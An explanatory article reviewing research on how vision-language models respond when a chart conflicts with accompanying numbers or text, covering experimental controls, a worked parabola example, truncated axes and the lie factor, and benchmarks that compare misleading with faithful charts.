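# When a misleading chart overrides the data: how vision-language models handle conflicting inputs

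## Charts, data and the ways they can disagree

A vision-language model, which some papers call a "multimodal large language model", is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. People use these models to answer questions about charts, summarise reports with figures and analyse datasets, often with the numbers and a plot of them in the same prompt. The two usually agree, but someone may attach last year's chart to this year's spreadsheet, a designer may start a bar chart's axis at 90 instead of zero, or a report may include a number that its own graph contradicts.

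A prompt contains a source conflict when two of its inputs support different answers to the same question. Which input the model follows is an empirical question. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, found that a wrong chart beside correct raw numbers made two commercial models less accurate. False text can also make models less accurate at recognizing images. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 95.3% to 43.5% on a picture-recognition test when the prompt included a false description.

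### How numbers and charts reach the model

A language model splits text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that the network can compute with. Model families split numerals differently. Qwen models give every digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a single token for each number of up to three digits. Qwen models therefore split 1847 into four tokens, while the other models split it into "184" and "7" if they cut from the left. The token "184" then stands for 1,840, which the model can only work out from the digits that follow. This kind of chunking hurts arithmetic, so raw numbers, though exact, are not always easy for a model to use.

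A chart goes through more steps before it reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 square patches and computes a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces them to 256, each representing a square 56 pixels wide, and a final step converts these to the length of the language model's token vectors. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a similar process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token".

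No step on this path converts the chart's values into digits. If the top of a bar moves up by ten pixels, a few vectors change somewhat, and the model has to infer the new value from those vectors and the ones that encode the axis labels.

The two routes then meet in the model's context, where the image vectors enter like those of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it for Qwen2.5-VL. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the result as one sequence of visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the accompanying text and then those of the question. The model builds its answer through attention, an operation that scores every earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. Because the total is fixed, more weight on the chart leaves less available for the text.

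The model can distinguish image from text. Qwen3-VL, for instance, encodes each visual token's vertical and horizontal position in the picture. But nothing in the input format marks a source as authoritative, so a prompt instruction or training must lead the model to favor the spreadsheet over the chart.

Models that take text and images in one context can still handle one better than the other, even when the content is identical. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compares the same school arithmetic problems as plain text and as pictures of that text. InternVL3-8B solved 78.0% of them as text and 42.5% as pictures. When the picture also contained a line asking the model to think step by step, the score rose to 70.6%, so illegible words can't have been the main problem.

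### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose a company sold 50, 52 and 54 machines in three successive years, and a bar chart of these sales starts its axis at 49. The last bar is five times as tall as the first, although sales grew by 8%. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) call this kind of design flaw a misleader. They test models that receive only the chart and a question.

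Showing a model only a misleading chart tests override only indirectly, because the model has not seen the data in another form and so has drawn no conclusion that the chart could overturn. The natural comparison is with a faithful chart of the same data. A lower score on the misleading chart might mean that the distortion misled the model as it does people, or just that the odd design was harder to read.

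**A mismatched chart beside correct numbers.** A prompt lists four monthly temperatures, 12, 15, 19 and 24 degrees, but the attached line chart plots 24, 19, 15 and 12. The model is asked whether it got warmer. The chart may be drawn correctly, but it shows different data. Because the prompt text already contains the right answer, an experimenter can remove the chart, ask again, and compare the responses. Li and colleagues ran this direct test of override.

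A chart can conflict with a written report. For example, a bar chart might show that 40% of households have a dog, while the accompanying report gives 55%. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) assembled 229 such conflicts using real charts and questions from ChartQA, a standard test of chart reading. They paired each chart with a report that supports a different but plausible answer. In the prompt, they tell the model that the sources conflict and that neither takes priority.

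This design measures modality preference, the tendency to follow the image rather than the text or the reverse. Although Ghosh and colleagues also tested each source alone, the results are only indirect evidence about override, because nothing in the prompt favored the report, so a model that follows the chart has made no mistake. The report also gives the answer more directly, since it states the figure in words, whereas the model may have to find the right bar in the chart and read its height off an axis. Ghosh and colleagues list this difference among their limitations.

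### Override as a comparison

A chart overrides the data when it changes the conclusion the model would have drawn from the data alone. Establishing this requires two runs, because a single answer doesn't show what the model would have concluded without the chart. The experimenter asks the same questions with the data alone and with the data plus a wrong chart, and subtracts the second accuracy from the first. Another run, with a blank image in place of the chart, shows how much of the difference comes from simply having an image.

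Here is how that might look for 200 questions. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 160 | 80% |
| Data and a blank image | 156 | 78% |
| Data and a wrong chart | 98 | 49% |

Accuracy falls by 31 points when the wrong chart is present. A blank image alone lowers it by 2 points, so the other 29 are due to what the chart shows.

The subtraction gives a net figure, which can hide changes in both directions. Suppose the wrong chart turned 68 correct answers into wrong ones and, by luck, 6 wrong answers into correct ones (160 − 68 + 6 = 98). The model then lost 42.5% of its 160 correct conclusions, although the net drop is only 31 points. Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to the chart, because commercial models don't always return the same answer to the same prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues ran one set of clean arithmetic conflicts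 twice through GPT-5.6-Luna, 65.9% of the attributable answers followed the text the first time and 60.2% the second. Anyone counting changed answers therefore needs to know how many change between two runs of the data alone.

The blank image is a useful control because even an empty picture can change a model's behaviour. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote shorter answers whenever any image was attached. A blank image may be too weak a control, though, because irrelevant pictures with content can lower accuracy more than blank ones. Cai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B science questions that it could answer from the text alone and added irrelevant pictures. It scored 85.8% with a black canvas, 86.0% with a white one and 85.9% with random pixels, but 77.5% with an unrelated photograph and 69.3% with an unrelated screenshot of an app.

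None of those pictures suggested a wrong answer, so a picture's content lowers accuracy just by being there. A screenshot full of labels and boxes is arguably closer to a chart than a photograph is. Some of the 29 points in the invented example could therefore come from this kind of distraction. A stricter control would pair the data with an unrelated chart, such as a rainfall chart beside machine sales data. Testing the correct chart also helps. If it raises accuracy while the wrong chart lowers it, the chart's content must account for a good part of the effect.

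### Adoption, blending and confusion

A drop in accuracy, even in a well-controlled test, does not show why the model failed. Suppose the data table gives 40 and the chart shows 60. A model that answers 60 has adopted the chart's answer. One that answers 50 may have blended the two sources. An answer of 7 matches nothing in the prompt, so the contradiction or the extra material probably confused the model. All three errors lower an accuracy score by the same amount, but they call for different remedies. Telling a model to trust the table might help if it is adopting the chart's answer, but do little if it is confused.

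Researchers classify each answer by the source it follows. Ghosh and colleagues sort answers into image-following, text-following, neither, ambiguous and invalid, and they calculate preferences only from answers that match exactly one source. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark for contradictions between images and text, uses a language model to label each answer as image, text, none or "conflict", which means that the answer points out the contradiction. The last label matters because researchers can't tell whether a model noticed the disagreement if the prompt allows only a single answer, as in *Which Source Wins?*.

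Pan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL answered 85.4% of questions correctly from images alone. When the prompt included text that contradicted the image, its accuracy against the image fell to 47.3%. Tracing the answers to their source suggests that nearly all of this drop came from the model adopting the text's answers rather than from general confusion. The text matched 42.2% of its answers, and about 10.5% matched neither source, which is less than the 14.6% it got wrong when it had only the image.

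Tracing works only if the model can read both sources. Pan and colleagues account for this by defining a conflict as a case where the model's most probable answer from the image alone differs from its most probable answer from the text alone. If the chart shows 60 and the text gives 40, but the model misreads the chart as 40, its two answers match and there is no conflict under this definition. Testing the model on each source separately can reveal such misreadings.

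Blending is the hardest of these to detect because it can show in an answer only where intermediate answers exist. In one experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line from one cue in the image and another in words. Because the estimates fall on a scale, one can calculate the weight each cue receives. If the words put the marker at 40, the image puts it at 60, and the estimates average 55, the image has received three quarters of the weight.

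When there are only two options, the answer cannot fall between them. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) models such choices as a sum of evidence from both sources, in which the less reliable source contributes less. The model therefore appears to have adopted one source outright, even though both influenced its answer.

An intermediate answer doesn't prove that a model blended the chart and the data, either. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the wrong chart showed a single cluster of points while the data held up to five, and the models tended to report two. When the data had three or more clusters, two was between the sources' answers and could have been a compromise. But the same models undercounted clusters in every condition, including with the data alone, so "two" may be their usual error made somewhat worse.

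### Which source ought to win

When a chart and a table disagree, the table may be the one that is wrong. A typist may have dropped a digit, or the spreadsheet may not have been updated for a year while the chart comes straight from the instrument. Pan and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where a scan may be the primary evidence and the patient's written details should not overrule it, and driving, where camera images should take precedence over a risky navigation instruction.

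In experiments, the design determines which source, if either, counts as correct. Li and colleagues generated their datasets first and then drew the wrong charts from altered or different data, so the original numbers were correct by design. In *Words or Vision* (2025), the image is always correct, and a language model writes two descriptions for each image and question, one accurate and one that leads to a completely wrong answer. In *Which Source Wins?*, the chart shows the original data and the report is invented, but the scoring treats neither as correct.

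A model that reads images accurately and always follows them over text would score well in *Words or Vision*, where the descriptions are false, and badly in the tests by Li and colleagues, where the charts are wrong. A score on conflicting inputs therefore means little unless one knows which source the experimenters made correct. Outside the laboratory, neither source is guaranteed to be correct.

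## A wrong chart placed beside the raw numbers

The most direct test of override comes from a study by Li and colleagues, who tested whether a scatterplot helps a model analyse data that it also has as numbers. To check that any gain came from what the plot showed, they also tried a blank image and a plot that did not match the data. The mismatched plot lowered accuracy in all three tasks. They posted the study in July 2025 and presented it that November at IEEE VIS, a data visualization conference.

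### Five versions of each prompt

The study covers two commercial models, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Li and colleagues generated all the data themselves, which let them control the difficulty and ensured that neither model had met the datasets in training. The models had to count clusters, recognize a parabola or find an outlier. Each task had four levels of subtlety with 100 datasets per level, so there were 1,200 datasets in all. Both models received every dataset in five forms:

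- the numbers alone
- the numbers and a blank white image
- the numbers and a wrong chart
- the numbers and the correct chart
- the correct chart alone

That makes 12,000 trials, with one response for each combination of dataset, model and form of input.

The numbers were a list of values separated by spaces and rounded to four significant figures. Li and colleagues shuffled the points before listing them, so neighboring points on the chart could be far apart in the list. The charts were default scatterplots from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, with blue points and unlabeled axes. The data and charts had no identifiable subject, such as sales or temperature.

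The prompts asked the models to identify patterns, trends and features of interest. A response succeeded only if the model mentioned the right feature without being asked about it specifically. Because the request was so open, its exact wording matters, but the paper does not give it.

### How Li and colleagues made the wrong charts

Each cluster dataset had 120 points, divided evenly among two to five centres and spread around each centre with a standard deviation of 0.6. Li and colleagues discarded any dataset in which points from different clusters came within 2 units of each other, so the groups were clearly separate. For the wrong chart, they drew 120 points as a single cloud around the average of the true centres, with a standard deviation of half the distance from that average to the farthest centre.

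If the data have two clusters, one around (2, 5) and one around (8, 5), the wrong chart shows a single cloud around (5, 5) with a standard deviation of 1.5. The cloud is densest where the data have no points. A third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the responses by recording how many clusters each one named.

In the outlier task, all but one of 50 points follow a sloping line. Li and colleagues shifted the remaining point vertically until it stood well away from the trend. The wrong chart shows the data before this shift, so it matches the numbers at every point but one. The outlier is subtler when its height is less unusual among all the heights in the dataset. On a line that climbs from 0 to 10, a point at height 5 near the right-hand end is far below its neighbours, but 5 is an ordinary value, so a search of the list for extreme numbers would miss it. Li and colleagues used Gemini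 to judge whether each response explicitly flagged the right point, and checked about a tenth of the evaluations by hand.

The parabola datasets have 20 points, evenly spaced from left to right, on a curve that rises, peaks and begins to fall, with some random noise. Nine, seven, five or three of the points lie beyond the peak, and the fewer there are, the harder the curve is to recognize. The wrong chart replaces the curve with the straight line that fits it best, at the same horizontal positions and with the same noise. (The paper prints the curve as y = ax² + bx with positive coefficients, which would bend upwards. Since "opens down" is among its success criteria, the first term presumably needs a minus sign.)

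A simple text search scored this task. A response succeeded if it contained "quadratic", "parabola", "parabolic", "concave" or "opens down". The words "curved", "nonlinear" and "polynomial" did not count.

### A worked parabola

One example is the curve y = 5x − 0.5x², sampled without noise at 20 points from x = 0 to x = 5.7 in steps of 0.3. The curve peaks at y = 12.5 when x is 5. As in the hardest datasets, only the last three points lie beyond the peak, and the final point is at y = 12.3.

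The least-squares line through these points is y = 2.57 + 2.15x. The curve's slope at any x is 5 − x, so at 2.85, the midpoint of the x values, it is also 2.15.

| x | Curve (the numbers) | Best-fit line (the wrong chart) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| 4.5 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| 5.1 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 5.7 | 12.3 | 14.8 |

The line fits the data well by the usual measure, accounting for about 89% of the variance (1 − 35.6/312.2). Here 35.6 is the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the line, and 312.2 is the sum of those between the curve and its own average. The wrong chart also has the same horizontal range, average height and overall upward slope as the numbers. A model that checked the chart against such summary figures would find little wrong.

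Because of the bend, the curve rises by 10.5 between x = 0 and x = 3 but by only 1.8 from there to the end. The line rises by 6.5 and then 5.8 over the same intervals. To find the bend in the numbers, a model has to sort the shuffled points and compare the early rise with the late one. The fall after the peak is a weaker clue because it is only about 0.24, or 2% of the vertical range, and a little noise can hide it. The flattening is visible on the correct scatterplot without any calculation, but the wrong one doesn't show it.

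Even so, a model could catch the mismatch by comparing individual points. The last point has a height of 12.3 in the list but 14.8 on the chart.

### Results in the three tasks

The wrong chart produced the worst results in every task, and its effect was by far the largest on parabolas. There, adding the straight-line chart cut successes by more than half compared with any other condition, including the raw numbers with a blank image.

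The strict word list does not explain this drop, because looser descriptions such as "nonlinear" and "curved" also declined. These words were common when the models had only the numbers, or the numbers and a blank image, but up to eight times rarer with the wrong chart. Li and colleagues conclude that a graphic "can override a model's interpretation and discussion of raw data".

Cluster counts were already poor with the numbers alone, and accuracy dropped sharply between two clusters and three. For datasets with four or five clusters, the correct chart made GPT-4.1 at least 2.3 times as accurate and Claude at least 1.7 times. Nearly all errors in this task were undercounts. Among Claude's wrong answers on five clusters, 51% were off by more than one with the numbers alone, compared with 8% with the correct chart.

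When the chart showed a single cloud, both models usually answered two and did worse than with the numbers alone. Only 7 of the 800 responses in this condition (400 from each model) mentioned that the chart and the data disagreed.

The wrong chart again gave the worst results for outliers. Both models generally did at least as well with the numbers and the correct chart together as with the correct chart alone. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because finding an outlier means retrieving specific values, whereas clusters and curves are properties of many points.

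### When adding the numbers did harm

Adding the numbers to a correct chart sometimes hurt performance. On parabolas with five points beyond the peak, Claude succeeded 3.7 times as often with the chart alone as with both. GPT-4.1 also did slightly better without the numbers when three points lay beyond the peak.

One possible reason is that a list of numbers prompts a model to write a statistical summary, which can leave out the shape of the curve. When given only numbers, the models often calculated averages, ranges and variances in their responses, and Claude used such terms up to ten times as often as when it had only the chart.

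At the hardest level, with three points beyond the peak, Claude had almost no successes in any condition. However, it wrote "logarithmic", "logistic" or "sigmoid" in 25% of responses with the numbers alone and in 91% with the correct chart. These answers count as failures, but they describe curves that bend, so the correct chart apparently helped Claude detect the bend even though the score doesn't reflect it. In the worked example, 17 of the 20 points are on the way up, so a curve that rises and levels off is not an unreasonable reading.

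*TSRouter* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with other models. The models were asked for the order of three phases in a series that grew exponentially, then linearly, then logarithmically. Three text-only models read the numbers and mistook the opening phase for linear growth, probably because its early increases look small as digits. Three vision-language models answered correctly from a plot, but two of them switched to a wrong answer when they also received the numbers, even though both the plot and the numbers were correct. One of the two, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote that "the text data biases toward interpreting it as linear". This is a single example that the researchers picked as an illustration, and a model's account of its own error may be wrong.

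A larger comparison suggests that such interference depends on the task. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TSRBench*, gave three OpenAI models questions about time series as numbers, as a correct plot, or as both. These are the percentages of correct answers in two of the 15 tasks:

| Task and model | Numbers | Plot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition, o4-mini | 73.1 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
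| Pattern recognition, GPT-5-mini | 72.2 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Pattern recognition, GPT-5 | 75.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Anomaly detection, o4-mini | 61.2 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Anomaly detection, GPT-5-mini | 63.6 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| Anomaly detection, GPT-5 | 61.2 | 69.8 | 61.2 |

In pattern recognition, adding the numbers to the plot made little difference. In anomaly detection, it returned GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to exactly the scores they had with the numbers alone. This looks like the reverse of what Li and colleagues found, where the numbers interfered with the curve task but not the outlier task, but the two studies test different kinds of anomaly. TSRBench includes anomalies of shape, such as a pattern that breaks off or a signal that flips, while an outlier in the other study is one point with one value.

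In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), models write captions for time series from the numbers, some background information and a plot that agrees with the numbers. Removing the plot changed most models' captions only slightly, and sometimes made the values in them more accurate. This is some evidence that charts have little influence, but a model that had relied on the plot could write much the same caption from the numbers, so the test doesn't show what the models would have done with a wrong plot.

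### Does this amount to override?

The parabola task gives the best evidence that the chart's content influenced the models' answers. Given the numbers alone, the models often described a curve. When a chart of a straight line was added, they mostly stopped doing so, and their answers shifted toward what the chart showed. A blank image did not have this effect, so the presence of an image alone cannot explain the change.

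The models did change which features of the data they mentioned, though. A response that reports only a steady upward trend omits the flattening of the curve but doesn't deny it. If the prompt had asked whether the rise slows down, the models might have checked the numbers and answered correctly. The result therefore applies most clearly to people who paste in a dataset and a chart and ask for a general description.

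Alternatively, the models may not have drawn any conclusion from the numbers in that response, so the chart had nothing to overturn. Finding the bend in a shuffled list is harder than reading a scatterplot, and a model that relies only on the scatterplot never weighs the two sources against each other. The outcome for the user is the same, but the remedy might be different. If so, asking the model to analyse the numbers before it looks at the chart could help. The study has no condition that would separate the two explanations.

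The cluster result is harder to interpret. On data with two clusters, Claude answered two in every condition, so the wrong chart did not change its conclusion. On the harder datasets, the answer of two matched neither the data nor the chart. It would help to know how many clusters the models see in the chart's single cloud, but none of the five conditions shows the wrong chart alone. If they see two, they may have misread the chart and adopted that answer. If they see one, a compromise between the sources or their habit of undercounting becomes more likely.

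In the outlier task, a model that trusts the chart reports no outlier, and a model distracted by the extra material may well make the same error.

Even correct charts can lower scores, perhaps by distracting the model. In *Seeing Is Not Deciding*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the chief executive of a company, giving them either a written report alone or the report with correct charts of the company's figures. The charts raised the average score for forecasting risks from 0.457 to 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they lowered the average for dividing a budget under numerical limits from 0.661 to 0.585. All nine models did worse on that task, including Claude Opus 4.8, which fell from 0.685 to 0.620.

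Distraction of this kind is unlikely to be the main cause in the study by Li and colleagues, because their correct scatterplots had the same format as the wrong ones and generally led to better results than the numbers alone. Some of the loss could still come from having to handle two mismatched sets of points, whatever the wrong set shows.

The design also leaves out prior knowledge. Because the data were synthetic and the axes unlabeled, prior knowledge gave the models no basis for favoring a line or a parabola. Real charts show subjects that models have learned about. Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, altered well-known datasets to reverse familiar relationships and showed models the resulting plots. In one, horsepower and fuel efficiency in cars no longer had their usual negative relationship, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both still reported a clear negative one.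 Their prior knowledge overrode a plot that accurately showed the altered data. A wrong chart may therefore have much less influence when it contradicts a model's prior knowledge, and perhaps more when it agrees with it.

### Tools, reasoning and newer models

Li and colleagues note that they used simple tasks, synthetic data and two models, neither of which had advanced tools or extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering). The parabola task is easy for a model that can run code. In the worked example, adding an x² term to the fitted equation raises the explained variance from 89% to 100%.

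Tests with correct plots suggest that such help has limits. On the TSRBench questions, Yu and colleagues added computed statistics to the prompt, including measures of trend, turning points and signs of outliers. When the prompt already contained both the numbers and the plot, these statistics raised GPT-5's overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. Its accuracy rose 3.1 points in anomaly detection and fell 2.2 in pattern recognition. Turning reasoning off made several models much worse at questions about causes, forecasts and decisions, but had little effect on perception questions, which include those about patterns and anomalies. More reasoning may therefore do little to help a model spot a pattern, though it could still help a model notice that two inputs disagree.

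Models can also misread a plot even if they wrote the code for it. In a later test, Posit had models produce plots and then interpret them. On unaltered material, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. If the plots contradicted what the models were likely to expect, Claude and Gemini did better when they saw only the image and had not written the code.

The override effect may also depend on the design of the chart. Li and colleagues used only plain scatterplots. Keith-Norambuena (2026), in *Toward a Machine Bertin*, cites their study as early evidence that charts can help AI systems and notes that nobody yet knows which designs help most. The review also describes a benchmark in which slight changes to charts, harmless to human readers, lowered the scores of open models by up to 34.5%. Because models can be this sensitive to design, it is hard to predict from default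 scatterplots how large the override effect would be on a labelled line chart or a crowded dashboard.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the five-condition experiment on models from 2026. The newest models can still draw false conclusions from charts they read correctly. In *TerraArt*, Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026) showed these models contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value, and asked whether a marked point was higher or lower than its surroundings. Only two lines had values printed on them, both correct. The researchers varied which of the two numbers was closer to the point.

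GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.6% of the questions correctly when the nearer number belonged to the innermost line around the point, and 58.6% when it belonged to the next line out. Accuracy fell from 99% to 75% for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 96% to 48% for Claude Opus 5.5. The models had no separate list of numbers, so the test cannot show whether they would trust a picture over such a list. But on maps of real terrain, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that adding one sentence with the values of the lines around the point improved the judgement of every model they tried it on.

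## Charts that distort the data they draw

Li, Sun and Wattenberg's wrong scatterplots showed different data from the numbers beside them. In a chart with a misleader, such as a truncated axis, the conflict is inside the chart, where the shapes suggest one answer and the axis labels, legend or printed values support another. The correct values are still readable in most such charts, so a model's answers give some idea of whether it relies on the shapes or the labels.

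### Truncated axes and the lie factor

A bar chart shows each value as a length, which works only if the bars start at zero. Suppose two shops sold 100 and 115 bicycles, and the chart's vertical axis starts at 90. The bars are then 10 and 25 units tall, so the second is 150% taller than the first, although the second shop sold only 15% more bicycles.

In his 1983 book on chart design, the statistician Edward Tufte measured this kind of exaggeration with the "lie factor", which is the size of the difference in the graphic divided by the size of the difference in the data. Here it is 150 / 15 = 10, while an undistorted chart has a lie factor of 1.

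If two bars have values *a* and *b* and the axis starts at *c*, the chart shows a relative difference of (*b* − *a*) / (*a* − *c*), and the true one is (*b* − *a*) / *a*. The lie factor is the first divided by the second, or *a* / (*a* − *c*), so it depends only on the first value and where the axis starts. An axis that starts at 50 would double the apparent difference between the two shops, and one that starts at 99 would multiply it by 100.

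A careful reader ignores the bars' lengths, follows the top of each bar to the axis, reads off 100 and 115, and calculates the difference.

### Other misleaders

**Inverted axes.** A 2014 chart of gun deaths in Florida put zero at the top of its vertical axis. The line dropped sharply after 2005, when the state passed its "Stand Your Ground" self-defence law, so deaths seemed to have fallen when they had risen. *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023), a test of how well people handle misleading charts, cites this as a real-world example. Comparing the numerical values at the two ends of the line gives the correct direction.

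**Dual axes.** Suppose a shop's bicycle sales rise from 100 to 110 and its helmet sales rise from 20 to 40. If the left axis covers exactly the bicycle range and the right axis covers exactly the helmet range, the two lines can coincide, although bicycle sales grew by 10% and helmet sales doubled. If the lines cross, the crossing point means nothing, because the designer can move it by changing either scale. The reader has to match each line to its axis and read each one separately.

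Perspective enlarges the front slices of a three-dimensional pie chart and shrinks the back ones. Printed percentages solve this problem. Without them, readers must correct for the viewing angle by eye, which is difficult.

**Area.** If a designer makes a bubble's radius proportional to its value, doubling the value quadruples the bubble's area. A 100% increase then looks like a 300% increase, a lie factor of 3. Making the area proportional to the value removes this exaggeration, but people tend to underestimate values shown as areas. Tonglet and colleagues include this milder problem in their list of misleaders. With either scaling, the reader needs printed values or a size legend.

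**Unsuitable encoding.** A line that joins one year's sales in Leeds, Madrid and Oslo may seem to show growth, but the cities have no natural order, and reversing them would turn the apparent growth into a decline. The reader can catch this by checking the labels on the horizontal axis.

On a shaded map, a rainbow palette can make sharp borders appear between regions with similar values. If the shades are out of order, a darker shade no longer reliably means a larger amount, and if they are nearly identical, they hide differences between regions. Matching each region to the legend corrects the first two problems, but may not help when the shades are too close to tell apart.

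An axis with an inconsistent scale can also mislead. One line chart in *CALVI* has the labels $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $31,000 and $32,000 spaced equally up the axis. Income per person grew by about $20,000 from 2000 to 2003 and by about $6,000 from 2005 to 2008, but the later growth looks faster.

In a few cases, even a careful reader cannot get the answer from the chart. Another *CALVI* question is about the trend in book prices from 1960 to 2020, but the chart covers only 1997 to 2012, so the correct response is that the chart does not contain enough information.

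Whether a chart misleads also depends on the question. Ge and colleagues note that an inverted axis may fool someone who asks for the trend, but not someone who looks up the value for one year. They therefore built each question around a task that the misleading feature affects, and included at least one wrong answer that follows from that feature. This let them distinguish people the chart had fooled from people who had made some other mistake. After testing the full set on 497 people, they kept 45 questions.

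### Models and people on misleading charts

Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models on 143 questions about misleading charts, covering 17 ways a chart can mislead, and on 124 questions about ordinary charts. Some questions came from *CALVI* and others from *CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a test that asks what a chart shows and whether it would mislead a human reader. Tonglet and colleagues wrote questions for 42 real-world misleading charts and took more questions about ordinary charts from VLAT, a standard test of how well people read charts.

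Tonglet and colleagues presented the paper in July 2026, but these 19 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The models averaged 26.4% accuracy on the misleading charts, about the same as the 25.6% expected from random guessing, and about 24 points higher on the ordinary charts. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 39.9% on the misleading charts and 71.8% on the ordinary ones.

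An average close to chance does not mean the models were guessing, because a misleading chart points towards a particular wrong answer. A model that consistently follows the shapes can do worse than chance. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, correctly answered 56.2% of the multiple-choice questions about ordinary charts but only 19.1% of those about misleading charts, where guessing would have given about 31%.

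People also do badly on these charts. The table compares the models' average accuracy with results for people from the original studies.

| Test and type of chart | People | Mean of 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| *CALVI*, ordinary | 80% | 52% |
| *CALVI*, misleading | 39% | 24% |
| *CHARTOM*, ordinary | 89% | 48% |
| *CHARTOM*, misleading | 49% | 22% |

People scored higher than the models in every row, but misleading charts roughly halved accuracy for both. The models' low scores on misleading charts therefore partly reflect how poorly they read charts in general.

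The models did better on the real charts, averaging 34.7%. Some of this probably came from prior knowledge rather than chart reading, since the charts show public events the models could have learned about in training. Tonglet and colleagues found 22 questions that could be answered from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it.

Stored knowledge can't help a model detect a misleading chart when the data are new, and many later models may rely on it less. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) examines whether models follow a chart or their stored knowledge. Nine of 15 models tended to follow the chart, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.3 and the largest Qwen3-VL model tended to rely on stored knowledge.

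Tonglet and colleagues also tested a few models from 2025 on the same questions. GPT-5 scored 55.9% on misleading charts and 89.5% on ordinary ones. It scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both, but its gap of 33.6 points was slightly larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31.9.

### Two impressions of the same data

These gaps are hard to interpret because many of the ordinary charts show different data from the misleading ones and come with different questions. In a second experiment, Tonglet and colleagues used four pairs of charts that Lauer and O'Brien had designed for a 2020 study of human readers. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one draws it in a misleading way. The 19 models rated what they saw on a scale from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). There is no correct rating, but a consistent reader should give both charts the same one.

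Truncating the axis shifted the ratings significantly for a pair of bar charts (p = 0.007) and a pair of line charts (p = 0.006). The ratings did not differ significantly for a pair of bubble charts or a pair of pie charts with a 3D effect. On average, the models' ratings shifted about as much as people's ratings did in the earlier study. Four pairs are too few for firm conclusions about each misleading technique. A question about "a little" or "a lot" also arguably prompts the reader to report an impression.

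### The Deception Score

Larger tests have also lacked a proper comparison. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) introduced a set of more than 3,000 questions about misleading charts. Leading models score below 50% on it, according to *Navigating the Mirage* (2026). But the set has no faithful versions of its charts, so a wrong answer could be a reading error that the model would have made on any chart of the same data.

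Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* and respond with a benchmark, VisDeception. It has 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight kinds of distortion. Both charts in a pair come from the same table of real data and differ in one deliberate design change. The model answers the same question about each chart by choosing from seven ordered options, and a script computes the correct option from the data.

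One pair of charts compares the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool, which differ by about 15%. The question asks how large the difference is, and the correct answer is option 3. The misleading chart has a truncated axis that makes the gap look far bigger, so a model that relies on the lengths of the bars will choose a higher option.

For pair *i*, let *G* be the correct option, *O* the model's answer on the original, faithful chart and *M* its answer on the misleading one. The Deception Score is the average extra error over all *N* pairs:

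Deception Score = (1/*N*) × Σ ( |*Mᵢ* − *Gᵢ*| − |*Oᵢ* − *Gᵢ*| )

If the correct option is 3 and the model chooses 4 on the faithful chart and 6 on the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. The first row below is this example, which comes from Mahbub and colleagues. The other rows are invented.

| Correct option | Answer on faithful chart | Answer on misleading chart | Contribution |
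|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

In the second row, the model misreads the data by the same amount both times, so the score correctly attributes none of the error to the misleader. A test with only the misleading chart would have counted the same answer as a failure caused by deception. The score misses the misleader's effect in the third row, where the model's answer moved two options, from one step too low to one step too high, but the size of its error stayed the same. In the last row, the distortion happens to cancel the model's usual mistake.

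*The Perils of Chart Deception*, an earlier study by the same group (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), measured only how far a model's answers moved between the two charts. That method would detect the shift in the third row, but it cannot distinguish a harmful shift from a helpful one.

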